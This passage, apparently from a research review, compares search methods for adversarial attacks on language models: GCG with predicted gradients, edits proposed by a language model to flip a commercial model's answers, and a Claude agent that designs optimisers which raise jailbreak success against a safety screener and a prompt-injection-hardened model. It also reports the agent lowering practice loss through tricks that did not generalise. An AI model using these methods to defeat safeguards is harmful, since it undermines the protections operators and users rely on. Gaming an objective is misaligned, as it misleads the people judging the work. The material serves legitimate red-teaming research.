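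Predicted gradients did better inside GCG, where they only produce a shortlist of candidates. Success rates stayed about the same, and wherever the attack worked at all, it produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second. Fitting the formula took 160 to 260 seconds in one of the embedding tests, a delay the faster attack would make up after roughly 1,300 to 2,100 prompts.

The paper's random baseline draws text at random, with no search. On Qwen2.5-3B, it succeeded on 5.9% of requests from one benchmark, compared with 50.9% for GCG with predicted gradients. A harder test would keep GCG's loop but fill the shortlist at random. An optimiser of that kind came close to GCG in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, so the loop, rather than the predictions, may explain some of the success here.

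### Language models that propose candidates

A random change to a text usually produces nonsense, whereas a language model can propose sensible, purposeful changes. This made even blind sampling of programs from a language model competitive with code evolution. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to attack Jev, the commercial model that answers fixed questions with probabilities. In most of the attacks, a language model reads the earlier proposals and their scores, then proposes 24 edits at a time. The search keeps the best edit so far and stops when it succeeds or the budget runs out.

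The kind of edit mattered far more than the number of queries. Replacing words with synonyms changed at most 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions, using up to 256 queries per question. Adding a plausible but faulty argument changed 77.2%, using up to 96 queries per question. Repeating the original questions changed just 0.17% of the decisions, so random variation in Jev's answers explains almost none of these changes.

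Hu and colleagues also found that, on a sample of 465 cases, the first proposal succeeded in 13.1% and the full search in 43.2%. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of feedback, because the full search had many more attempts. If every case were equally hard, four independent proposals would be enough to reach 43%. The cases were not equally hard, so more would be needed. Comparing the search with blind sampling on the same budget would show how much the feedback helped.

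Without further search, the edits also changed between 34.0% and 51.7% of the correct decisions of eight open models, compared with 46.3% for Jev. They apparently exploit weaknesses that many such models share, which makes them good starting points for a search on a new model.

Edits proposed by a language model need checking because they may change the task. If an added sentence makes a different answer correct, a model that changes its decision has not made a mistake. A review done mostly by other language models rejected 28% of the 7,802 edits, mainly for this reason. An automatic search favours such edits unless its objective excludes them.

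### How far better search design still helps

*Claudini* tests how much existing attacks can be improved when the attacker has gradients. An AI agent reads the code and results of existing attacks, writes a new optimiser, runs it with a fixed amount of computation, and uses the result to design the next. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and tested about 100 versions on the random-token task described earlier, where knowledge of language cannot help.

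The comparison includes random search, in the form of PRS and several other gradient-free methods. The table gives the mean loss on targets that neither the agent nor the tuning program had used. Llama-3-8B was also new to both.

| Optimiser | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search (PRS) | 12.03 | 9.82 | 9.62 | 12.33 |
| GCG, usual settings | 7.62 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
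| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| Best tuned existing method | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent's design, version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

Most of the improvement came from switching from random search to gradient-guided search. Tuning and redesign then reduced the average loss by more than half. But on Llama-2-7B, the agent's design did worse than GCG with its usual settings, even though the agent had used that model during development.

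The researchers put random search (PRS) at a disadvantage by removing its template and starting text. They also didn't tune it, because they tuned only the 25 existing methods with the lowest losses and PRS fell just outside that group. Tuning lowered GCG's loss by about a quarter, and a similar reduction would still leave PRS far behind on this task. The gap may be much smaller on natural target text.

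Better optimisers also produced more successful attacks. On a model that screens requests for safety, the best of 33 existing methods succeeded on 47.5% of 40 unseen requests, while the best designs from two separate runs of the agent succeeded on 75% and 80%. In a prompt-injection test on a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist such attacks, the success rate rose from 82% with the best tuned method to 100% with a method designed by the agent.

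The agent, Claude, had few new ideas and made most of its progress by combining parts of published attacks and adjusting their settings. Its best loss on the practice targets was 2.12 when it started with only GCG, compared with 0.12 when it started with the full collection of attacks. With the full collection, it had beaten the best of Optuna's 2,500 trials by its sixth version. But Optuna could change only the numerical settings of each algorithm, while the agent could rewrite the algorithm itself, so this is more a comparison of search spaces than of search methods.

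The agent also found ways to lower the practice loss without improving the optimiser. In one run it tried many random seeds and started new attacks from earlier solutions, but neither helped on unseen requests. All the agent's designs require the target's gradients, so they don't show how much a better search design would help an attacker who can only make queries.

### Matching the method to the problem

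In the table, *n* is the number of variables.

| Feature of the problem | Method to try | What it adds to random search | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of variables, a long narrow valley and thousands of queries | CMA-ES | The direction of the valley | About 4*n*² queries each time it renews most of its matrix |
| Few variables and at most a few hundred slow evaluations | Bayesian optimisation, ideally two kinds combined | Predictions for untried inputs | Computation grows with the cube of the number of evaluations |
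| A smooth objective and short steps | Gradient estimation with reused queries | Slopes measured in earlier rounds | Old slopes mislead the search if it moves far |
| Many similar targets | A learned optimiser or a warm start | Patterns shared between problems | Training may take millions of evaluations |
| A similar model whose weights are available | Surrogate gradients, then random search where they fail | A direction that takes no queries | Little help if the models rely on different features |
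| The target's own weights are available | Gradient-guided search | The slope in every direction | Needs more memory, and gradient masking can defeat it |
| Text or programs, where most random changes are useless | Proposals from a language model | Knowledge of which changes make sense | Uses many tokens, and edits may change the task |
| Misleading gradients, good random changes already known, and any success is enough | Accept-if-better random search | – | Slow in narrow valleys and stuck on flat regions |
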